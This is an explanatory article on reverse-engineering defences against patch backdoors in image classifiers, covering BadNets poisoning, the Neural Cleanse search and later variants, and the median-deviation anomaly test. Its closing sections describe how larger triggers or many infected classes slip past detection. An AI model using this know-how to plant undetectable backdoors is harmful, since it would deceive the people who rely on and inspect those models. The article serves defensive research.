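# Reverse-engineering defences against patch backdoors in image classifiers

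## Patch triggers and what a defender has after training

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into the classifier so that it outputs a label the attacker chose, called the target class, whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture. The classifier still labels ordinary pictures correctly. A patch trigger is a visible pattern that replaces part of the picture, such as a sticker on a road sign, sunglasses on a face, or a few bright pixels in a corner.

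Someone who receives a finished classifier can try to run the attack backwards, a method called trigger inversion. For each label, the defender searches for a small patch that would push many pictures into that label, and infers from the results whether somebody tampered with the model and which label is the target. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a multi-year programme by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but also as computationally intensive.

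### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image, usually scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights wᵢ, adds constants bᵢ and applies a simple non-linear function φ, so layer i outputs aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The softmax function then turns the final numbers into one probability per class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability. For a 28 × 28 grey image of a handwritten digit, the network takes 784 numbers as input and produces ten probabilities.

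A training algorithm runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from their labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. The network learns what a stop sign looks like only from these images and labels, so a person who controls some of them partly controls what it classifies as a stop sign.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that later work on backdoors largely starts from. In its scenario, a user pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the returned weights if the network scores well on images the user held back. The dishonest trainer picks a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on copies of them, relabels the copies as the target class, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. To fit this training set, the network has to associate the trigger with the target class while still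 classifying unstamped images correctly.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the digits carrying the pixel did not get the attacker's label. They then moved to photographs of US road signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The three resulting networks classified between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work, but one photograph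 is not enough to estimate how often it does.

### Replacing pixels

Two objects describe a patch trigger. The mask m says which pixels the patch replaces and how strongly, and the pattern v says what replaces them. With x for the original image and x′ for the altered one,

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In a colour image the same mask value applies to all three channels of a pixel. Four grey pixels are enough to see the formula at work:

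| Original x | Mask m | Pattern v | Result x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | anything | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8 |

Where the mask m is 0, the original image is kept, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. Patch attacks normally use only those two values. A defender who searches by improving a guess in small steps needs a mask that can change gradually, so *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), one of the first defences of this type, lets m take any value from 0 to 1.

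Other backdoors add a faint disturbance u to the whole image instead of replacing a patch of pixels. The altered image is x′ = x + u, with values outside the valid range clipped back into it. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) tested a chessboard pattern that raised every other pixel by about 0.005, little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People could not see the pattern even on close inspection, but the trained classifiers assigned about 97% of the altered images to the target class.

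The two families are small in different senses. Faint disturbances are commonly measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The chessboard pattern had a norm of 0.2. Wang and colleagues used a white square of 4 × 4 pixels as their trigger on MNIST. In the dark corner of a digit image, it changes 16 of the 784 pixels by about 1 each, which gives a norm of about 4, twenty times that of the chessboard pattern. A defence that looks for disturbances of small norm is therefore poorly suited to finding patches. The natural measure of a patch is the area its mask covers, and the defender has to work out both the mask and the pattern.

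### Where the patch sits and whose images it converts

The attacker also chooses where to put the patch. With fixed placement, every poisoned image carries the patch in the same spot, as with the white square in the corner. With varied placement, the mask depends on the image. Gu and colleagues, for example, located each sign in its photograph and scaled the sticker to fit. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, put a tennis ball into photographs of chihuahuas wherever it looked plausible, and labelled the results "Abyssinian", a breed of cat.

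A patch in a fixed position is easy to add by computer, but the trigger can become much less effective if the patch moves even slightly. In one experiment in the 2020 paper, shifting a fixed patch by a single pixel at test time cut its success by half or more. A network trained on varied positions learns the pattern independently of its position, which suits an attacker who wants to put a real object in front of a camera. A defender searching for the trigger has to get the position right only if the placement was fixed during training.

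A source class is a class whose images the attacker wants the trigger to convert to the target class. In the attack that Wang and colleagues take as standard, every class except the target is a source class. A partial backdoor has only some source classes, possibly just one. One reason for an attacker to prefer a partial backdoor is that few objects blend into the images of every class. A bird in the sky, for example, goes unnoticed in a landscape but looks out of place in an underwater scene. Covering many source classes may also take more poisoned images, which makes a human inspector more likely to spot one. BadNets also included an attack in which the trigger caused each digit to be classified as the next one up. This makes every class a target, a case that Wang and colleagues exclude by assuming that the attacker leaves most labels untargeted.

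Attackers do not fully control which classes a partial backdoor affects. In their 2019 paper, Xiang and colleagues trained 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using the chessboard pattern for half of the classifiers and a four-pixel disturbance for the other half. They poisoned only pictures of automobiles, with "truck" as the target. When they added the same pattern to pictures from the eight remaining classes, many of the classifiers labelled large shares of those "truck" as well. The researchers called this unintended effect on classes the attacker never poisoned "collateral damage". Whenever their detector found the attack but named the wrong source class, the trigger caused more than 88% of the images in that class to be labelled "truck".

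One explanation for this collateral damage is that some classes look like the source class, and the network does not separate them cleanly when it learns the trigger. *L-RED* (2020), a paper on detecting faint triggers, offers another possible reason, that the network learns the trigger independently of the source class. If that were the only cause, all the other classes should be affected about equally. The paper's averages over ten classifiers show two classes affected more than the rest, so resemblance probably plays some part. These measurements come from faint patterns, though the 2020 paper by Xiang and colleagues describes the same effect for visible patches. Heavy collateral damage makes a partial backdoor behave much like one aimed at every class, which helps a defender identify the target but makes it hard to tell which source classes the attacker chose.

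### What the defender has, lacks and wants

The defender works after the classifier is trained and before it is used. They have its full structure and weights, and a small "clean set" of correctly labelled, untampered images from every class. They do not have the training data, so they have never seen a poisoned image and have no hint of what the trigger looks like. They also lack both the data and the computing power to train a replacement.

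Defenders often have a trained model without its training data. An organisation may run an old system whose training data is lost, and the user of a phone app never had the data. Reese and colleagues report that IARPA's programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations buy their models from vendors, download them from public repositories or adapt networks that others trained.

Researchers make different assumptions about what data the defender has and whether the defender can alter the model. In the 2020 paper, the clean set ranged from 200 images per class down to nine per class for a face recogniser. Wang and colleagues ran most of their searches on the training images, which a real defender would not have, but they report similar results with held-out test images. They also allow the defender to alter the model. In their 2019 paper, Xiang and colleagues rule out retraining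 during detection because they consider a clean set usually too small for it.

The defender has four goals:

- to detect whether the classifier contains a backdoor;
- to name the target class and, for a partial backdoor, the source classes;
- to recover the patch;
- to repair the model, or at least to block inputs that carry the trigger.

Identifying the target label is useful even when the model cannot be repaired. A hospital or factory with no other classifier can still rely on the predictions that do not involve the suspect label. Repair tends to reduce accuracy slightly on ordinary images, and as Reese and colleagues point out, the owner of a model that never had a backdoor loses that accuracy without any benefit.

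### Why accuracy on clean images reveals nothing

Accuracy on a clean set does not show whether a classifier has a backdoor. None of the images carries the trigger, so the test never activates the backdoor, and the attacker also aimed for high accuracy on such images during training. The table compares backdoored classifiers with counterparts trained without poisoned images. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class.

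| Task and trigger | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| 43 German road signs, white square | 96.8% | 96.5% | 97.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Faces of 65 people, white square | 98.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| US road signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% | Gu and colleagues |
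| CIFAR-10 photographs, butterfly | 88.1% | 86.9% | 98.0% | Xiang and colleagues |
| Pet breeds, tennis ball | 88.7% | 90.0% | 84.0% | Xiang and colleagues |

The differences in accuracy on clean images are small and vary in sign. In six of the nine attacks in the 2020 paper, the backdoored classifier scored slightly higher on clean images than its counterpart. Most of these attacks needed few poisoned images (150 among 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 tasks), too few to disturb what else the network learned.

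A backdoor sometimes lowers accuracy on clean images. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A defender who could compare the backdoored network with a clean one might grow suspicious. But the defender has only the backdoored network, and without a comparison, 76.3% looks like the accuracy of a mediocre classifier.

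Trying every possible patch is also infeasible. A grey patch of 4 × 4 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about 3 × 10³⁸ forms, not counting its possible positions in the image. The problem is approachable because the defender has the weights, and can use them to calculate how the probability of a class would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. These calculations can guide the search for a trigger.

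### The four premises

Wang and colleagues picture a backdoor as a shortcut. To turn pictures of every other class into class t, a patch normally has to overwrite a good deal of what they show. A planted trigger does it with a few pixels. Write δ(t) for the smallest patch that sends images of all other classes to t, and |T| for the size of the trigger that the attacker planted for t. Then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i.

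The left-hand inequality holds almost by definition. The planted trigger is itself a patch that makes the classifier output the target class, so the smallest such patch cannot be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality is a claim about how networks behave. For a partial backdoor, the same reasoning applies to each pair of source and target classes separately.

To judge from this description whether a particular model has a backdoor, a defender relies on four premises, each building on the one before.

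1. **A compact pattern sets off the backdoor.** The attacker's trigger, or some part or variant of it, covers a small area and converts most images of the source classes.
2. **The search finds such a pattern.** Starting from the weights and the clean set, trigger inversion returns a recovered patch that works about as well for its size. It need not look like the original.
3. **The target class then stands out.** Its recovered patch is much smaller than those of the other classes or, if the defender fixes the size in advance, converts a much larger share of images.
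4. **Clean models show nothing similar.** In a classifier that nobody tampered with, no class stands out in this way, and small patches that convert many images to one class by accident, known as natural triggers, are rare or recognisably different.

The defender infers an attack from an odd result, which assumes that clean models don't produce such results. A backdoored model passes inspection if the trigger is not compact, the search misses it, or the target class doesn't stand out from the others. If a clean model also yields one suspiciously effective patch, the defender rejects a sound classifier or loses accuracy by trying to repair a backdoor that doesn't exist.

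## Searching for the mask and the pattern together

Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues) treats trigger inversion as an optimisation problem and solves it once for each class. The mask m and the pattern v are both unknown, so the search adjusts them at the same time. Many later defences reuse this search, so the second premise, that a compact trigger will be found, depends largely on how well the search works.

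### Why a planted trigger shortens the way to the target

Wang and colleagues describe a classifier as dividing a space of image features into regions, one per class. In their simplest example, classes A, B and C lie in that order along a line. A change that turns every B and C into an A must move the farthest C across all of B's region. Poisoned training adds a second direction, which measures how strongly an image shows the trigger. The classifier labels any image that scores high in this direction as A, wherever it lies on the original line. A change no larger than the trigger can now turn every B and C into an A.

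Strictly, this bound holds only if the trigger converts every image. Some of the triggers that Wang and colleagues planted converted only about 97% of test images, while their search requires a patch that converts more than 99% of the clean images it uses. A patch that meets this requirement could be larger than the planted one. They report that detection hardly depends on the exact threshold, so the gap seems to matter little in practice.

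### The objective

For a candidate target class t, the search looks for the m and v that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, where x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v,

averaged over the clean images x. Here f(x′) stands for the probabilities that the classifier gives the altered image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability of class t. If the classifier gives t a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, and at 99% it is 0.01. The L1 norm |m| is the sum of all the mask values, and the number λ sets how heavily the size of the mask counts against the loss.

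The size term is necessary because a large enough patch can make the classifier assign any image to class t, whether or not t has a backdoor. For example, a mask of 1 everywhere, with a picture of class t as the pattern, replaces every image with that picture. The defence can therefore distinguish backdoored classes from clean ones only by the size of the patch.

Masks made only of zeros and ones would give the search nothing to follow: a 28 × 28 image has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, and no gradual path leads from one to the next. With a continuous mask, the defender can calculate how the objective responds to a slight change in each value. For one pixel of a grey image, let g be the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel of x′ gets brighter. The chain rule then gives two rates of change for the whole objective:

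- with respect to the mask value, g(v − x) + λ;
- with respect to the pattern value, g · m.

If a pixel has x = 0.2, v = 1 and g = −0.5, brightening it lowers the loss, and raising the mask value changes the loss at a rate of −0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.4. If λ is 0.1, adding it gives a total of −0.3, and the search raises the mask value. If λ is 0.5, the total is +0.1, and the search lowers it. The search therefore covers more of a pixel only while doing so reduces the loss at a rate greater than λ.

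The L1 norm falls when a mask value drops from 0.6 to 0.5, so it can guide the search towards a smaller mask. A count of covered pixels would measure size more directly, but it wouldn't change. The two measures are equal when all mask values are 0 or 1, but the L1 norm doesn't distinguish ten fully covered pixels from a hundred pixels covered at 10%.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a class t as the candidate target and gather clean images from the other classes.
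2. Start with a random mask, a random pattern and a small λ.
3. Apply the mask and pattern to a batch of images, run the results through the classifier and compute the objective.
4. Calculate the rates of change for every mask and pattern value, and adjust the values with Adam, a standard optimiser that sets a separate step size for each variable. Keep all values within their allowed range.
5. Check what share of the images the classifier now assigns to t. If it is above 99%, raise λ to press for a smaller patch. If it is below, lower λ.
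6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the patch stops changing, then record m, v and |m|.
7. Do the same for every other class, and test whether any class has an unusually small mask.

Wang and colleagues say only that they adjust λ during the search to keep the conversion rate above 99%. *BEAGLE* (2023), a later paper on reconstructing attacks from captured examples, describes this as gradually increasing λ until the trigger is small. For classifiers with many classes, Wang and colleagues also stop most searches early to save time.

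### What the search recovered in the first tests

Wang and colleagues ran the search on six backdoored classifiers. They had backdoored four of these themselves, using a white square as the trigger. The other two were face recognisers that other researchers had backdoored with the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons strongly.

| Classifier | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask (L1 norm) |
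|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German road signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The recovered mask was smaller than the planted trigger in every case, as the bound predicts, and every recovered patch converted more than 97.5% of the images. In the two Trojan Attack models, the search found a patch about a tenth or a sixth the size of the planted trigger, in a different part of the image, so a network can evidently respond to much less than the attacker's full trigger.

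Wang and colleagues tested whether a more complicated trigger might keep the search from converging. They replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels and still detected the backdoor in all four of their own models. They also detected triangle and checkerboard triggers on road signs. These conditions were favourable, though, because the planted patches stayed in one place and worked on every class, and the search could use the training images.

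### When λ is too large or too small

The result of the search depends heavily on λ. An empty mask has no size penalty but leaves the loss unchanged, say at 6.9. A patch of size s that brings the loss close to zero has a penalty of λs, so it gives the lower total only if λ is below 6.9/s, which is 0.43 for a patch of size 16 and 0.07 for one of size 100. Suppose a defender fixes λ at 0.2 for all classes. The search recovers a planted 4 × 4 square for the target class, but for a clean class that needs a patch of size 100, it returns an almost empty mask that converts no images, because that gives a lower total. Judged by mask size alone, the clean class then looks like the target. To avoid this, the algorithm adjusts λ according to the conversion rate.

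Xiang and colleagues reported both kinds of failure in their 2020 paper, which tested Neural Cleanse on nine attacks. On CIFAR-10, when λ was too large, the patch stayed small but did not convert enough images. When λ was too small, the search returned a large mask scattered over the image, unrelated to the planted trigger. They chose λ by hand for each attack, with values from 0.1 to 0.6. They used 0.1 for four of the five CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.6 for the fifth, so a setting that suits one classifier may not suit another, even one trained on the same kind of images. The fifth attack also used a different network and a different trigger, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

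Xiang and colleagues chose λ so that the patch for the true target class would be small and effective. A real defender doesn't know the true target, so they couldn't tune the search this way. Even with this advantage, Neural Cleanse detected only two of the nine attacks. The choice of λ probably wasn't the main reason, because each attack had a single source class and Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that converts images from all classes. In the two attacks it detected, the trigger happened to work on other classes too. The experiment is good evidence that λ must be chosen carefully, but it doesn't show how many backdoors Neural Cleanse would miss with a badly chosen λ when the trigger works on every class. It also didn't test the automatic adjustment of λ, since the paper lists one hand-picked value per attack.

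Reese and colleagues, summing up IARPA's programme in 2026, still list the need for careful tuning among the drawbacks of trigger inversion. Xiang and colleagues addressed this by fixing the mask in advance and searching only for the pattern, which removes λ.

### Changing pixels without a mask

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, attribute the problem to multiplying the mask by the pattern. Where the mask value is 0, the pattern's rate of change given earlier, g · m, is also 0, so the search has no information about which colour would be useful there. Where the pattern matches the images' own colour, v − x is close to 0, so the search gains almost nothing by raising the mask value. A useful pixel can therefore stay out of the patch because its colour is wrong, while its exclusion keeps the colour from being corrected. The search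 can then settle on a local optimum, a patch that no small change improves although a much better one exists.

Xiang and colleagues raised the related concern that a search for a mask and a pattern has no natural starting point, unlike a search for a faint disturbance, which can start from no disturbance. A poor starting point can lead to a large patch unrelated to the trigger.

Tao and colleagues' second complaint is that the L1 norm permits many small mask values. They ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, looking for a patch that makes it label aeroplanes as dogs. A large share of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. One patch altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the test images. The small values could not simply be set to zero, because when the researchers removed them in order of size, the success rate began to fall quickly at about 150 pixels.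 Their own method found a 39-pixel patch that worked on 83% of the images.

That method has no mask. It gives each pixel and colour channel two unbounded variables, b⁺ for brightening and b⁻ for darkening, and alters the image by

x′ = clip(x + ½(tanh(b⁺) + 1) · M − ½(tanh(b⁻) + 1) · M),

where M is the largest pixel value, 255, and "clip" cuts the result back to the valid range. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so each of the two terms runs from no change to the greatest possible change:

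| b | ½(tanh(b) + 1) | Change in pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0025 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 127.5 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 254.4 |

A pixel with both variables at −3 is practically unaltered, and a small step in either variable barely affects it. The search can therefore leave a pixel alone without hitting an exact value, and can still alter it later. A single variable with a change of tanh(b) · M could also raise or lower a pixel's value, but it gives no change only at b = 0, where the curve is steepest and a step of 0.1 moves the pixel by 25 levels. When the researchers tried one such variable instead of two, the search altered all 1,024 pixels of the CIFAR-10 images.

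The size penalty adds up similar tanh terms over all pixels, taking the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, with a gentler slope to smooth the search. A weight still balances this penalty against the classification loss. Tao and colleagues adjust it according to the success rate, much as Wang and colleagues adjust λ, so the new formula doesn't remove the difficulty of setting the weight. It also describes a patch less directly. A full brightening or darkening turns a colour channel to 255 or 0 in every image, as a real patch would, but the result of an intermediate change depends on the original colour.

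### Speed, size and success rate

The main comparison used a clean classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Tao and colleagues picked eight pairs of classes, such as turtle and kangaroo, and gave each method 50 images of the first class. They included a third method, adapted from an earlier attack called CW, which starts by altering all pixels and permanently stops altering the least important ones after each round. The table averages each method's results over the eight pairs.

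| Method | Minutes per patch | Pixels altered, of 50,176 | Unseen images converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.2 | 26,473 | 42% |
| Adapted CW | 968 | 1,605 | 1% |
| Tao and colleagues | 4.3 | 578 | 62% |

The new search was 2.15 times as fast as Neural Cleanse and converted 20 percentage points more of the unseen images. Its patches altered between 32 and 61 times fewer pixels, which the paper rounds up to two orders of magnitude. Counting altered pixels is somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse, which penalises the sum of the mask values, so a pixel altered by 5% adds little to the penalty but counts in full in the table. The success rates don't depend on how altered pixels are counted. Over all class pairs of a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, the new patches converted 78% of images, while Neural Cleanse patches converted 66% at their full size and 40% when cut to the size of the new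 patches.

All of these patches are natural triggers, found in classifiers without a backdoor, so the results are better evidence about the optimiser than about detection. A search can overestimate the size of the smallest patch that works for a class, but it can't underestimate it. An overestimate for a clean class does no harm and even widens the gap to the target class, but an overestimate for the target class hides the backdoor. A better optimiser finds smaller patches for both, so it helps the defender only if the target's patch shrinks more.

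The results on backdoored classifiers are more modest. Tao and colleagues added their search to K-Arm, an existing detector built on Neural Cleanse, and ran it on 300 classifiers from IARPA's competition, half of them with a coloured polygon as the trigger. K-Arm was already close to 90% accurate, and the new search added at most two percentage points. The search also lost its speed advantage, and each classifier took 8% to 10% longer. One likely reason is that planted triggers required the full formula, whereas on clean classifiers the researchers could use a faster version without tanh in the altered image. They suspect that learning a trigger gives a network more complicated decision boundaries, which require a smoother search.

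The new search made a larger difference with WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. On four published WaNet models, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, below the usual alarm level of 2, while the new search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15. For these models at least, the patch for the target class shrank more than the patches for the other classes, and Neural Cleanse had missed the backdoors partly because its optimisation had failed.

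### Changes to the search in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work still combines a classification loss with a limit on the trigger, but changes one or the other. *InverTune* (2025) searches for a mask and a pattern in CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions, and reports that the search usually converges within a few hundred steps. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) drops the mask and penalises the added pattern directly. An L1 term keeps the pattern from spreading over the whole image, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels reduces the number of edges. Judging by Tao and colleagues' observations, an L1 term alone may still leave many faint changes.

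*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) replaces the cross-entropy classification loss with the target's score minus the score of its strongest competitor. Cross-entropy pushes down every competing class in proportion to its probability, whereas the new loss pushes down only one at each step. According to the paper, this speeds up convergence however many classes there are. The method searches for a faint perturbation of the whole image, limited to 4 levels out of 255. Using the same loss for patches would take some care. Cross-entropy levels off once an image is confidently classified as the target, but the difference in scores can keep growing, so a search might keep adding unnecessary pixels despite a size penalty.

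*DeBackdoor* (2025) is designed for a defender who can only query the model and so cannot compute its gradients. It searches by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate and can therefore escape a local optimum.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) makes the change most directly relevant to Neural Cleanse. A small patch can push images into a class by imitating the class's real features or by using a planted shortcut. Only the target class has a shortcut, so the method discourages the search from imitating real features. The argument is exact for a simple linear classifier, in which the weights for a clean class are a combination of that class's training images. A search restricted to directions at right angles to all those images cannot raise a clean class's score. The target class's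 weights also include a contribution from poisoned images, so one of these directions can still raise its score.

For a neural network they turn this into a penalty, in three steps:

1. Take ten clean images of the candidate class and record their features, meaning the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer.
2. Learn which features the class depends on, by finding a weighting under which those features are enough to recognise the class and the remaining ones are not.
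3. Add a term to the Neural Cleanse objective that grows as the features of the patched images become more similar to these.

Yang and colleagues trained ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers for each set of images and ran every detector five times on each classifier. The backdoors in the table use a patch that works on all classes, and a detection counts only if the detector also identifies the right target.

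| Images | Backdoors detected, original search | With penalty | Clean models passed, original search | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 72% | 70% |
| German road signs | 72% | 82% | 62% | 74% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | 100% | 100% | 10% | 28% |

The penalty usually helps, though not in every test. With a single source class on CIFAR-10, detection of the patch fell from 94% to 90%. It rose from 48% to 66% when the attacker had also put the trigger on correctly labelled images of other classes, so that it would not work on those classes. These attacks used the fewest poisoned images that still gave a high attack success rate, which makes them harder to detect than most attacks in earlier papers.

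A verdict can also depend on chance. If the five runs on a classifier always agreed, every percentage in the table would be a multiple of ten. Neural Cleanse passed 72% of the runs on clean CIFAR-10 models, or 36 out of 50, so at least one classifier passed in some runs and failed in others, with only the random seed changed. A defender who repeats the search may therefore get a different answer. Repetition would not have fixed the TinyImageNet results, where the original search led to a false alarm in 90% of the runs on clean models and the improved one in 72%.

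## Deciding from the size of the recovered patches

The search gives the defender one mask size for each class, and the defender then has to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues compare the classes of a single model with one another. They call a class infected, meaning that a planted trigger targets it, if its mask is much smaller than is usual for that model. They don't use a fixed limit because the mask size for a clean class depends on the size of the images and on how much the classes differ. The comparison needs no second model, but it works only if most classes are clean.

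### The anomaly index

The median of the mask sizes serves as the usual size. To judge how far from it is too far, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. For class i with mask size sᵢ,

MAD = median of |sⱼ − median(s)| over all classes j,

anomaly index of class i = |sᵢ − median(s)| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large masks because these only mean that a class is hard to imitate.

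The table works this out for ten invented mask sizes.

| Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 11 | 0.9 |
| 62 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 65 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 72 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 75 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 78 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 85 | 14 | 1.2 |

The median size is 71. The median distance from it, the MAD, is 8, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 8, or about 11.9, and the smallest mask gets an index of 56/11.9 = 4.7. The same mask is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation. It does not inflate the MAD, which would still be 8 if the smallest mask had size 1 instead of 15.

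### What a threshold of 2 implies

Wang and colleagues state that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and they interpret an index above 3 as a 99.7% probability that the model is infected. These percentages are the shares of a normal distribution that lie within two and three standard deviations of the centre. They give the probability that a single clean class falls within those ranges, but a model has many classes, and any of them can cause a false alarm.

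About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. If clean mask sizes were normally distributed, a clean model with ten classes would have at least one class past the threshold about 21% of the time, and a clean model with 43 classes about 63% of the time. These estimates are rough because real mask sizes may not be normally distributed, but the risk of a false alarm can grow quickly with the number of classes.

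*CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, corrects for the number of classes, K. It sets aside the class with the most extreme score, μ, and uses the other K − 1 classes to estimate G, the distribution of clean-class scores. It then computes 1 − G(μ)^(K−1), the probability that the highest of K − 1 clean scores would exceed μ, and raises an alarm if this is below a cutoff such as 5%. For normally distributed mask sizes, the same rule would put the anomaly-index threshold at about 2.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for 43 and 3.9 for 1,283.

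### Six infected models and their clean versions

Wang and colleagues applied the test to their six backdoored classifiers and to clean versions of them. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean model had an index below 2, so the threshold separated the two groups without error.

The test was less precise at identifying the infected class. In the YouTube Face model, which recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the true target and 23 clean classes. In Trojan Square, one of the two face recognisers backdoored with the Trojan Attack, it flagged the target and one clean class. In the other four models it flagged only the target.

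Chance alone could account for the 23, since 2.3% of 1,283 is about 29. But the clean version of the same model had no class past the threshold, and Trojan Square had only one false flag among 2,622 classes. The sizes therefore cannot follow a normal distribution in all these models. A mask cannot be smaller than zero, so the index of a small mask cannot exceed the median divided by 1.4826 × MAD. With a median of 70 and a MAD of 25, this maximum is 1.9, which is below the threshold, so the test could not flag any class for having a small mask.

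Wang and colleagues consider the extra flags harmless, and useful as a warning about classes that are easy to attack. They found that repairing the falsely flagged classes reduced accuracy by less than 1%. A defender who can't repair the model and wants to know which label to distrust is worse off with 24 flagged labels than with one. Ranking the labels by mask size helps in that case, because the true target had the smallest mask in all six models.

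### How large a trigger can be

In these six models, the planted triggers covered between about 1% and 7% of the image. An attacker who plants a larger trigger can bring the target's mask closer in size to the others. In the invented example, increasing the target's mask from 15 to 47 would give an index of 2.02, and increasing it to 48 would give 1.94. The attacker therefore escapes detection with a mask of 48, even though the smallest clean mask is 60.

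Wang and colleagues tested this on 32 × 32 pixel images of German road signs by enlarging the white square from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. The recovered mask grew with the planted square, and detection failed once the square exceeded 14 × 14. The table lists this limit, the limits for other classifiers, and the largest number of infected classes at which detection still worked.

| Classifier | Classes | Largest trigger detected | Most infected classes detected |
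|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 18% of the image | 3 (30%) |
| German road signs | 43 | 19% of the image | 8 (19%) |
| PubFig faces | 65 | not reported | 24 (37%) |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% of the image | 375 (29%) |

The limit on trigger size depends mainly on how large a patch the clean classes need. Wang and colleagues link this patch size to the number of classes. A patch that has to convert images from many classes must be larger, so a larger trigger can still be an outlier. This fits the high limit for YouTube Face. But the digit and road-sign classifiers have almost the same limit despite having 10 and 43 classes, so other factors must matter too, probably including how widely the clean patch sizes vary.

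A white square covering a fifth of a road sign is conspicuous, and Wang and colleagues point out that people notice large triggers more easily. They concede that an attacker may be able to enlarge a trigger without making it more obvious. The size limits come from tests with white squares and may differ for other triggers. The index depends on the size of the smallest patch that works, which in the Trojan Attack models was far smaller than the planted trigger.

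### How many classes can be infected

An attacker can also plant a separate trigger for each of several classes. Suppose half of the classes in the invented example are infected, and the sizes are now 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85. The median falls to 45, far from every size in the list, so the MAD rises to 30. The smallest mask then has an index of only 31/(1.4826 × 30) = 0.7. No class comes close to the threshold, even though the sizes clearly form two groups.

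If four infected classes had patch sizes of 14, 15, 16 and 17, and six clean ones had sizes from 70 to 85, the index would still be 3.3. In real models, the method fails with fewer infected classes, because their patch sizes stand out less to begin with. Each additional infected class lowers the median and raises the MAD, even when far fewer than half of the classes are infected.

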